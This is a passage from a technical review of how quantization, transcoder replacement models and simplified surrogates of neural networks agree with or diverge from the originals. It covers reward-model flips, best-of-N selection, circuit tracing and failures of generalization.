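The formula does help explain why small models are more fragile. NF4 disturbed the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margins by about a third of their usual spread, but the 8-billion-parameter model's by only a tenth. In every combination, at least 89% of flips had an original margin below 2σ. In a test that combined RewardBench with the persuasive answers described below, 25% of the smallest model's comparisons had margins this small, compared with 7% of the largest model's.

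The formula works less well for generative judges, which are ordinary language models asked whether response A or response B is better. Their margin is the difference between the logits for "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the responses. Simple rounding flipped 37.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's decisions, while the formula predicted 23.6%. Many of the flips had margins of three to five σ, where a bell curve would predict almost none. The formula also predicted slightly too few flips for the larger Qwen2.5-7B judge in NF4.

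Even for reward models, an engineer may not need the formula. Dividing every margin by the same σ doesn't change their order, so the margins alone are just as good for finding the most likely flips. To estimate the overall flip rate, an engineer can run both versions on a sample and count the flips. With 200 RewardBench pairs, this count missed the rate on the remaining pairs by 1.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula did better when RewardBench was used to predict flips on the persuasive answers, where it was off by 0.6 points and the count by 3.4, because the new comparisons had wider margins. A different curve fitted to the margins did at least as well, so the advantage came from using the margins, not from this particular formula.

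### Different solutions with the same answer

Shewale and colleagues tested the practical effect of the flips by giving the 1-billion-parameter model and its NF4 version the same 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Each version picked the solution it scored highest.

| Result | Problems, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The versions picked different solutions | 503 |
| They picked different solutions, and neither had a tie for first place | 345 |
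| Their solutions had different final answers | 45 |
| Only the original's answer was right | about 14 |
| Only the NF4 version's answer was right | about 6 |

Two versions that were almost equally accurate on RewardBench selected different solutions as the best for half the problems. Some of this disagreement comes from ties. The 16-bit scores are so coarse that the 64 candidates shared only 32 to 39 different values, and a fixed rule chose among tied solutions. Without ties, the disagreement was still 34.5%.

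Almost none of these changes altered the final answer. When the answers differed, both were presumably wrong more than half the time. The original was right on about eight more problems than the NF4 version, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7, so the experiment doesn't show whether the NF4 version is a slightly worse selector or an equally good one. A larger Skywork model picked the original's choice in 49.7% of the disagreements.

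Selections change more often than benchmark decisions because the candidates are harder to separate. A RewardBench pair contrasts a good response with a worse one, while 64 attempts at one problem usually include many correct solutions, which reward models still rank, sometimes by wide margins. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An earlier Skywork model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. When a reward model's preference between two correct solutions is this arbitrary, reversing it still selects a correct solution.

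With more candidates, there are also more whose scores are close to the top. The two versions picked different solutions on 32.6% of problems with 8 candidates and on 50.3% with 64. The share of problems where the chosen solutions had different final answers rose only from about 3.5% to 4.5%.

Rounding a small reward model seems able to change its choices about as much as replacing it with a separately trained one. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), reward models pretrained from different random seeds had almost the same accuracy, but two such models chose different responses from 16 candidates more than half the time. With the same number of candidates, NF4 changed 40% of the 1-billion Skywork model's choices, and simple rounding changed 70% of the 0.6-billion model's. The tasks were different, however, with the separately trained models judging summaries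 and conversations and the quantized ones judging mathematics.

Mathematics is also a forgiving test, because many solutions lead to the same answer. If the candidates were letters or pieces of advice, the user would receive a different text whenever the selection changed, and there would be no final answer to check to see whether the change mattered.

### Which benchmark figure predicts changed selections

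Shewale and colleagues repeated the 64-candidate test with five more quantized models, each compared with its own original. The selection column leaves out ties:

| Quantized model | Loss of accuracy on RewardBench (points) | Flips on RewardBench | Different selection | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2 billion, NF4 | 0.60 | 3.0% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| GRM 2 billion, simple rounding | 0.84 | 5.0% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
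| Skywork 1 billion, NF4 | 0.03 | 4.0% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Skywork 1 billion, GPTQ | 4.22 | 9.2% | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| Skywork 0.6 billion, NF4 | 2.08 | 6.8% | 47.7% | 7.1% |
| Skywork 0.6 billion, simple rounding | 4.96 | 12.3% | 65.7% | 9.6% |

Selections changed five to eight times as often as answers in every case. Across the six models, the rate of changed selections correlated more strongly with the flip rate on RewardBench than with the loss of accuracy (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77).

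That advantage rests on one model. Both measures order the two GRM models correctly, and both swap the fourth and fifth rows. They differ only on the Skywork 1-billion model in NF4, which is the third-least changed by selections. Flip rate ranks it second-least changed, while accuracy loss ranks it least changed. This shows how accuracy can mislead, but six models are too few to show that flips are generally the better predictor.

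Neither measure shows whether the new selections are worse. The researchers compared accuracy for all six models with four different numbers of candidates, making 24 comparisons. Four showed a clear difference, three of them for the same model, and in all four the original was more accurate by about one point or less. A loss of half a point could easily have gone undetected in the other 20.

### Persuasive wrong answers

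Most candidates in the last experiment were honest attempts. Shewale and colleagues also built a test in which a mistake would matter more. For each of 1,260 mathematics problems, they collected one correct solution and three wrong ones that another language model had written to be persuasive. A program checked the answers. They counted a reward model as fooled if it gave a wrong solution the highest score.

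| Reward model | Fooled, original | Fooled, simple rounding | Fooled, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 0.6 billion | 5.9% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Skywork 1 billion | 6.8% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Skywork 1.7 billion | 5.2% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Skywork 3 billion | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Skywork 8 billion | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| GRM 2 billion | 16.0% | 16.5% | 14.4% |
| GRM 3 billion | 9.0% | 10.0% | 8.3% |

Across the four smallest Skywork models, simple rounding caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones, so the quantized models chose the available correct solution less often than the originals did. Most of the damage came from the 0.6-billion model, with 71 harmful flips and 13 helpful ones, and the 1.7-billion model, with 35 and 12. The 1-billion and 3-billion models together had 40 and 29, a difference that chance could explain.

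Harmful flips were more common mainly because the original models were usually right. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with simple rounding, the original had judged 82% of the close comparisons correctly (on this test and RewardBench together). Quantization flipped 16% of the correct judgments and 31% of the incorrect ones, but there were so many more correct ones that harmful flips still outnumbered helpful ones by more than two to one.

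NF4 had opposite effects on the two families. It caused 73 harmful and 35 helpful flips in the four small Skywork models, but 13 harmful and 41 helpful flips in the GRM models. The GRM models became harder to fool even though they had lost accuracy on RewardBench in NF4. Among generative judges, NF4 made Qwen2.5-7B easier to fool and Mistral-7B harder. The researchers found no measurement on RewardBench that reliably predicted the direction of the effect, so they recommend testing for harm on the task where the reward model will be used.

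Quantization had no significant effect on any of the models they tested against a stronger adversary, although they had expected it to do more damage. A language model with 32 billion parameters wrote new wrong solutions, and they kept the three most attractive for each problem. These solutions often beat the correct one even in the original reward model, by too wide a margin for rounding to reverse. Quantization did the most damage when the wrong solution already nearly beat the correct one in the original model.

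### Training on the scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N selection but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. The harm from a flipped ranking therefore depends on whether the scores are used to select responses or to train a model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed this for a simplified language model in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. A wrong score for a response that the model almost never writes barely affects training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even speed up learning, because the model might otherwise settle on that response and stop improving. By this account, two quantized reward models with the same number of flips could train very different language models.

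Shewale and colleagues tested only the selection of finished solutions, so they don't show how much training with 4-bit rewards would change a model. Eisenstein and colleagues give some reason to expect the disagreements to grow during RLHF. They found that reward models agreed less and less about the responses of the language model being trained, especially when it was only weakly constrained to stay close to its starting point. Training pushes a language model towards whatever its own reward model overrates, and another reward model may not share those mistakes. Nobody has shown that disagreement between a quantized reward model and its original grows in the same way, and the growth may be smaller because the copy starts from the same weights.

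### Rescoring the close calls

Most flips occur between candidates with nearly equal scores, so an engineer can reduce selection errors with little extra compute by scoring every candidate with the quantized model and checking only the leading ones with a better model. Shewale and colleagues tried this with 32 candidates per problem. The 0.6-billion-parameter model, quantized by simple rounding, chose a correct solution 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the unquantized 8-billion-parameter model. About one point of the gap came from quantization and the rest from model size, although the size effect was too small to be certain.

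They then had the large model rescore every candidate whose score was within half a σ of the top score. This covered a quarter of the candidates and raised accuracy to 81.5%, at roughly half the estimated cost of using the large model throughout. But accuracy was about a third of a point higher when they rescored the same number of candidates starting with the highest-scoring, which requires no noise model.

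## Interpretable replacement models for language models

Engineers built most of the replacements described so far to save computation. Interpretability researchers instead build replacements that people can read, as Craven and Shavlik did with decision trees. Nobody deploys these models, so their disagreements with the original don't give users worse answers. But researchers may work out how a replacement functions and wrongly conclude that the original functions the same way.

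### Transcoders

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. The neurons in an MLP are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

A transcoder is a more readable substitute for an MLP. As Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe it, the transcoder takes the MLP's input h and computes

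z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is called a feature. Training adjusts the transcoder's weights, but not the language model's, so that the transcoder predicts the MLP's output with as few active features as possible. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, h has 1,024 entries and z has 163,840, and nearly all the entries of z are zero on any given token. With so many features, each one can specialise in a topic such as accounting. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

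In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built replacement models from cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes explanations shorter. On one prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer.

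### Running the replacement on its own

The full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and keeps the original attention layers. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. Its predictions had an average normalized error of about 11.5%. These errors compound because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original model.

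This replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts from a public collection of text and kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude those too easy to be interesting.

Because the test used low-confidence answers, which flip more easily, agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher than 50%. The original was also right on every test token, so each disagreement was a new mistake, with no corrections to offset it.

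The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy, nine points higher than Anthropic's figure, and calls this consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire doesn't say how it chose the tokens, so the difference doesn't show that its replacement model was better.

### A match forced by construction

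Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a second object, the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They first run the original and measure how far the transcoder's prediction is from the real MLP output at every layer and token. They then add this error back as a constant:

transcoder prediction + (MLP output − transcoder prediction) = MLP output.

They also copy the scaling factors in the original's normalization layers and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The local model then exactly matches all the original's activations and outputs on that prompt.

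The match would be perfect with any transcoder. If a transcoder always predicted zero, for example, the error term would contain the whole MLP output. The 100% agreement is therefore no evidence that the readable features reproduce the original model's computation.

To measure how much a local model relies on error terms, Ameisen and colleagues trace influence backwards from the answer through a graph of active features. The replacement score is the share of influence that leads back to the words of the prompt. The rest stops at error terms, which have no explanation. When the original completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", both local models matched it perfectly, but the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders.

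Sometimes the error terms account for nearly all of the computation researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Copying the attention patterns can also hide the important step. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on the attention patterns.

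### The same output but a different response

Two models can match on one input and respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther from it.

A smaller error term doesn't guarantee that a local replacement model better captures how an MLP responds to changes in its input. Suppose the MLP computes x² and a transcoder predicts 2x. At x = 3 the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the local model adds an error term of 3. If x rises to 4 and the error term stays fixed, the MLP gives 16 but the local model gives 8 + 3 = 11. A transcoder that predicts 6x needs a larger correction at x = 3, since it gives 18 and the error term must be −9. But at x = 4 its local model gives 24 − 9 = 15, which is closer to 16 because 6x has the same slope as x² at x = 3.

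A network's Jacobian is a table of slopes that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The roughly 9% of features that closely copied a single MLP neuron reached 0.3 by themselves, while the other features reached about 0.05.

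The features a transcoder learns can also depend on its random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different seeds, each with about a million features, and only about 22,000 features in one had a close counterpart in the other. Many of the rest had barely moved from their random starting values, so a different training method might produce more matches. Still, two researchers who study the same layer through separately trained transcoders could find largely different features.

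Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement without transcoders by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a small linear correction. It predicted the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its final probabilities were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. So a replacement that matches each layer more accurately doesn't necessarily match the final output more closely.

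### Transcoder adapters

A replacement model can agree more closely with the original by explaining less of it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when a language model learns to reason at length. It compares the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version that DeepSeek trained further on long worked solutions.

Their replacement keeps the reasoning model's attention layers, restores the base model's MLPs, and runs a small transcoder, the adapter, alongside each one:

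base MLP output + adapter output ≈ reasoning model's MLP output.

The adapter has to learn only what the extra training changed in the MLPs. Hu and colleagues measured how often each model's top token differed from the reasoning model's, on 5 million tokens that the reasoning model had written:

| Model | Top token differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: base MLPs, everything else from the reasoning model | 28.5% |
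| Hybrid with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 8.5% |

Without any readable features, the hybrid already agreed on 71.5% of tokens. The densest adapter raised agreement to 90.8%, a gain of 19.3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the MLPs, added 20.0 points with the same training text. Taking that gain as the achievable maximum, the densest adapter captured nearly all of it. The sparsest captured about three quarters, with an average of only 0.1 active features per layer, or about three per token across the whole network.

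This is strong evidence that a few features can reproduce most of the change in the MLPs. It doesn't show how the base model's MLPs work, because the replacement still contains them in their original, uninterpretable form.

The hybrid also shows that fairly high agreement on tokens does not guarantee similar behaviour. It matched the reasoning model on more than 70% of tokens, but it showed little sign of reasoning, and its answers were nearly as short as the base model's. The behaviour that Hu and colleagues wanted to explain depended on the less predictable tokens. With adapters, the replacement wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the reasoning model's gains in accuracy.

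### 98.7% on 150 prompts

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies assistants that store facts about a user between conversations. The language model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact or do nothing, and answers questions from the stored facts.

Mao and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Qwen-3 0.6B with transcoders and compared the replacement's top token with the original's on 50 prompts for each of three tasks. The two agreed on 98.7% of prompts (148 of 150). The comparison covered only one token per prompt, the one immediately after a fixed opening such as the start of a field named "answer". In the second task, the model only had to produce the start of one of four words.

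They don't report how often a simple baseline would have agreed on these prompts, or whether the replacement included error terms. If it did, the match would have been nearly perfect regardless of the transcoders' quality.

The missing detail affects a conclusion that Mao and colleagues use the figure to support. They switched off the ten features that seemed most important for each task and compared the effect with that of switching off random features. When the task was deciding what to do with a stored fact, switching off the chosen features changed the probability of the model's answer by 26 percentage points more than switching off random ones. They found no detectable difference on the other two tasks. They conclude that this small model lacks the circuits that larger models use for those two tasks, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the cause. If error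 terms produced that agreement, it doesn't rule out poor transcoders.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

| Replacement | Tokens tested | Agreement | Agreement without readable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLPs, 18-layer model | Correct predictions made with under 80% confidence | 50% | Not reported |
| Adapters, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | Text written by the reasoning model | 86.4–90.8% | 71.5% |
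| All MLPs, Qwen-3 0.6B | One token after a fixed opening, 150 prompts | 98.7% | Not reported |

These differences are weak evidence of which replacement is best, partly because the scores depend on how hard the test tokens are. Suppose a replacement agrees with its original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones (invented numbers). It would score 94% on a text in which nine tokens in ten are easy, but 50% on a test made up of hard tokens. The rows also differ in the models used and the parts replaced, so the comparison would not be entirely fair even if the tokens were the same.

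A replacement's score also depends on how it is run. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three methods: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing all of them but giving each transcoder the original model's clean activations, and replacing all of them and letting each layer's errors pass to the next. A replacement that reproduced every MLP's computation exactly would score about the same on all three. For an imperfect one, the first two methods leave out some or all of the compounding of errors that affected Anthropic's full replacement.

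A useful comparison would therefore test both replacements in the same way on the same tokens, and include a baseline like Hu and colleagues' hybrid. Even then, a good average wouldn't show how a replacement behaves on unfamiliar kinds of input.

### Testing the explanation on the original

Ameisen and colleagues agree that matching outputs don't prove matching mechanisms, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. If a feature has the role shown in the graph, changing it in the original should have the predicted effect.

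Researchers run the original model with its own MLPs and calculate the values, z, that the transcoder's features would have. They then choose new values, z′, and use the transcoder's decoder matrix, W_dec, to compute the resulting change in output, W_dec(z′ − z). They add this change to the real MLP output, which preserves everything the transcoder failed to capture.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are separate. The new last digit was harder to explain. An 8 would make sense if Haiku had added 9 and 9, but by the same logic, suppressing the features for a number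 ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and Haiku answered 91.

In a similar test, Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. They found features for the planned word and set them to zero, which made "an" less likely. On examples the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random active features, as a control, did not help. The effects were much weaker when they prevented the other features from responding, so the planned word seems to act partly through intermediate features.

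Hu and colleagues tested their adapters similarly. They traced words of hesitation, such as "wait", to 2.4% of the adapter features. Suppressing those features in the reasoning model shortened its answers and lowered accuracy only slightly. This is better evidence about the reasoning model than the 90.8% agreement, because suppressing the features changed that model's behaviour in a specific way that the explanation predicted.

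### How far the tests reach

Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to pass an intervention test. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. Suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the graph and the intervention calculate that link from the same weights, with the attention patterns held fixed. Measuring the effects on C and on the final answer is a more meaningful test of the graph.

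Because these interventions hold attention fixed, they also can't show how a feature changes what the model attends to. Researchers have some freedom in how they intervene. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of related features together and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so they used negative values instead. In one example, reversing a feature barely affected the answer, but setting it to minus five times its normal value had a larger effect. Such results can confirm that a feature pushes the answer in a certain direction, but not how much it contributes under normal conditions.

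The broader tests give mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). They diverged further with each layer, more in size than in direction. The graphs are therefore most trustworthy over a few layers, but an explanation of an answer usually has to span the whole network.

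As Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of features in their transcoders, the full replacement model agreed with the original more often, but the local replacement model's responses to interventions became slightly less faithful. Someone who chose a transcoder by its agreement score could therefore end up with one that reflects the original's mechanism somewhat less accurately.

Goodfire compared its transcoder with a mechanism that researchers had already studied in the original network, GPT-2 Small. The model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The researchers had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year and adjust as that year changes. In the transcoder, Goodfire found some features that favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, one that contributed only when the year ended in 11, and another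 that favoured even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire had selected these features using a single prompt, so features selected using more prompts might have looked more like the known mechanism.

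## Simplified models that match on familiar inputs and fail on new ones

Goodfire's features came from a single prompt, so they may describe GPT-2's behavior on that prompt better than its behavior in general. The same risk arises whenever researchers simplify a network using one set of inputs and then use the simplified model to predict what the original will do on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested such predictions on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023).

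### Brackets and code

One task used Dyck languages, which are strings of correctly nested brackets of several types. After "([]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The researchers trained the network on some nesting patterns and tested it on others, including deeper ones. The other task was completing computer code, and the new inputs came from programming languages absent from the training data.

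An attention head chooses which earlier tokens to draw on by comparing vectors, and Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in several ways:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most.
- Clustering sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each one with its group's average.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it over several.

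These versions are easier to study because a person can plot a few dimensions or label a cluster. They also looked faithful, since their predictions could closely match the original's on familiar inputs.

Agreement was often lower on the new inputs, though some simplifications showed no such gap. Part of the drop may simply be due to the original's margins, which are presumably smaller on an unfamiliar language, so the same disturbance flips more answers. Whatever the cause, someone who had checked the simplified network only on familiar code would trust it too much.

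In some cases the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version did not. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would wrongly conclude that the original network had failed to learn a general rule.

### Why the missing part looks unimportant

Dimensionality reduction usually relies on singular value decomposition (SVD). One stacks the network's vectors for many tokens into a matrix X and writes it as

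X = U Σ Vᵀ,

where Σ holds a list of strengths, one for each direction. Keeping the k strongest directions gives the k-dimensional approximation with the smallest total squared error on the vectors in X. Which directions survive therefore depends on which inputs supplied the vectors.

Suppose a network uses one direction on every input, with a value of +1 or −1, and a second only on very deeply nested inputs, where its value is 3. If 1% of inputs are that deeply nested, the two directions have average squared values of 1 and 0.09. Dropping the second direction keeps 92% of the total and changes nothing on 99% of inputs, but it removes the larger signal on the deeply nested ones.

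A network can rely constantly on a direction that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two independent facts about each input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on every test input. In the last layer before the output, the easy fact accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The few strongest directions separated inputs by the easy fact but barely by the hard one. Keeping only those directions would therefore lose the hard fact, which is half of what the network computes.

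### When the simplified model does better

Friedman and colleagues also found that a simplified network can generalize better than the original. Suppose that on a long string, the original gives 40% of its attention to the right bracket and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones (invented numbers). The mixture may lead it to the wrong answer. One-hot attention removes this interference by giving the right bracket all the weight. A researcher who studied the simplified version would expect the original to be more reliable than it is.

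Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, reports a similar reversal for house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. The errors are root-mean-square errors against the real prices:

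| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

On the highest-income homes, the surrogate matched the network as well as it had on familiar ones. But the network's predictions were much worse on these homes, and the surrogate was now more accurate. Fidelity didn't show this because it is measured without the real prices.

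### What an average guarantees

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the original on a share ε of inputs, and someone wants to know about a behaviour that occurs on a share μ of them. The disagreements within that subset can't exceed ε, the total, or μ, the size of the subset. Dividing by μ gives

disagreement within the subset ≤ min(1, ε / μ).

The surrogate reaches this limit if as many of its disagreements as possible fall inside the subset. At 98% agreement, ε is 2%. For a behaviour seen on 0.5% of inputs, ε/μ is 4, which the cap reduces to 1, so the surrogate may be wrong about that behaviour every time. This table gives the highest possible disagreement for behaviours of different frequency:

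| Overall agreement | Seen on 50% of inputs | On 10% | On 2% | On 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 4% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

A transcoder replacement that matches its original on 98.7% of prompts could still misrepresent any behaviour that occurs on up to 1.3% of them. A distilled student that agrees with its original on 85% of inputs could misrepresent any behaviour that occurs on up to 15% of them.

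These are worst cases. If the inputs divide into 200 behaviours of 0.5% each, a surrogate with 98% agreement can be wrong every time on at most four of them. A behaviour picked at random probably won't be one of those four, but researchers tend to study unusual behaviour. Disagreements also cluster on near ties and, after pruning, on particular classes, as earlier sections showed.

The same reasoning applies when the mix of inputs changes. If no input is more than r times as common in use as it was in the test, disagreement in use is at most rε. But if an input never appeared in the test, no such r exists and the bound does not apply. This is the case for Friedman and colleagues' deeper brackets and unfamiliar languages, so even perfect agreement on the familiar inputs would not guarantee agreement on these.

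A surrogate can also match a network's numerical predictions closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, and it explained 87% of the variation in real costs. A linear surrogate fitted to the network reproduced 92% of the variation in its predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in real costs. A linear model trained directly on the same data as the network explained 78%.

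No linear surrogate can beat the best linear model, so this one could not have matched the network's nine-point advantage, however faithfully it copied the network. Why it scored so much lower than the ordinary linear model is harder to explain. If both were the best possible linear fits on the test data, adding the difference between them to the network's predictions would raise the network's score to about 98%. That seems too high for predictions of medical costs, so some of the shortfall probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate.

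### Networks that agree until the inputs change

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which neither network is a simplification of the other. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same labels on the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The rules differ on strings such as "())(", which has two of each bracket but closes one that was never opened.

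Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so any two agreed on at least 98% of them. On 1,000 new strings with equal counts but bad nesting, a network that only counts should accept every string, and one that checks nesting should reject them all. Many of the networks came close to one of these extremes, so two networks that agreed on almost all the familiar strings could disagree on almost all the new ones.

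Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow on new ones, which is also a counterpoint to Friedman and colleagues. In some networks, an attention head separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

The heads did not always cause that behaviour. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but those with another type followed it more. A pattern inside a network can therefore help predict the network's behaviour even if it works against that behaviour. But the method needed hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings the researchers could check, and nobody has hundreds of differently trained versions of a large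 language model.

The same experiment shows a weakness in intervention tests. A part of the network that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may be essential on others. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24).

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Many researchers can't inspect the language model they want to understand, because its developer offers only paid access to its outputs. They study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

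They compared pairs of models at three levels:

- Prediction: the log-odds of the answer, log P(true) − log P(false).
- Attribution: how much the log-odds change when one sentence is deleted from the prompt.
- Mechanism: internal measurements, such as attention and how far a deletion shifts the model's final activations. This comparison was possible only for the five open models.

The measure was r², the squared correlation between the two models' values. For the typical pair, it was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions, so models that gave similar answers seemed to differ more in which sentences affected those answers. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the attribution r² to 0.17.

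Random variation explains little of the disagreement about sentences. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements, the noise alone would still have allowed an r² of at least 0.91 for every pair. But the gap between the two levels depends heavily on which questions one pools:

| Questions compared | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
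| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Two competent models both give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so their log-odds correlate strongly across all questions even if their confidence on individual questions is unrelated. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so this effect mostly cancels out. The 0.72 correlation therefore mostly reflects agreement about the answers, and doesn't show that the models' predictions are more alike than their reasons. The last two rows somewhat exaggerate the reversal, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers the correlation.

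The internal measurements predicted the attributions poorly. Average attention had an r² of 0.90 between open models, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, or about 20% when only the size of each effect was counted and not its direction. The amount a deletion shifted the activations was also very similar across models, at 0.84, but much of that similarity came from deleting the instructions at the start of the prompt, which shifts every model's activations a great deal. For sentences in the passage, the figure was 0.60.

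### Heat maps before and after quantization

A quantized copy starts from the original network's weights. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) tested whether such a copy also bases its answers on the same parts of an image. The study took five image classifiers, each trained to tell pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, rounded their weights to 8 or 4 bits, and compared heat maps of the image regions that mattered most before and after rounding.

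They made the maps with two methods. LIME hides random parts of an image, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. Grad-CAM works from the network's last convolutional layer, using the slopes that link its activations to the score for a class. These are the average correlations between the original's maps and the quantized version's:

| Network | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit |
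|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.958 |
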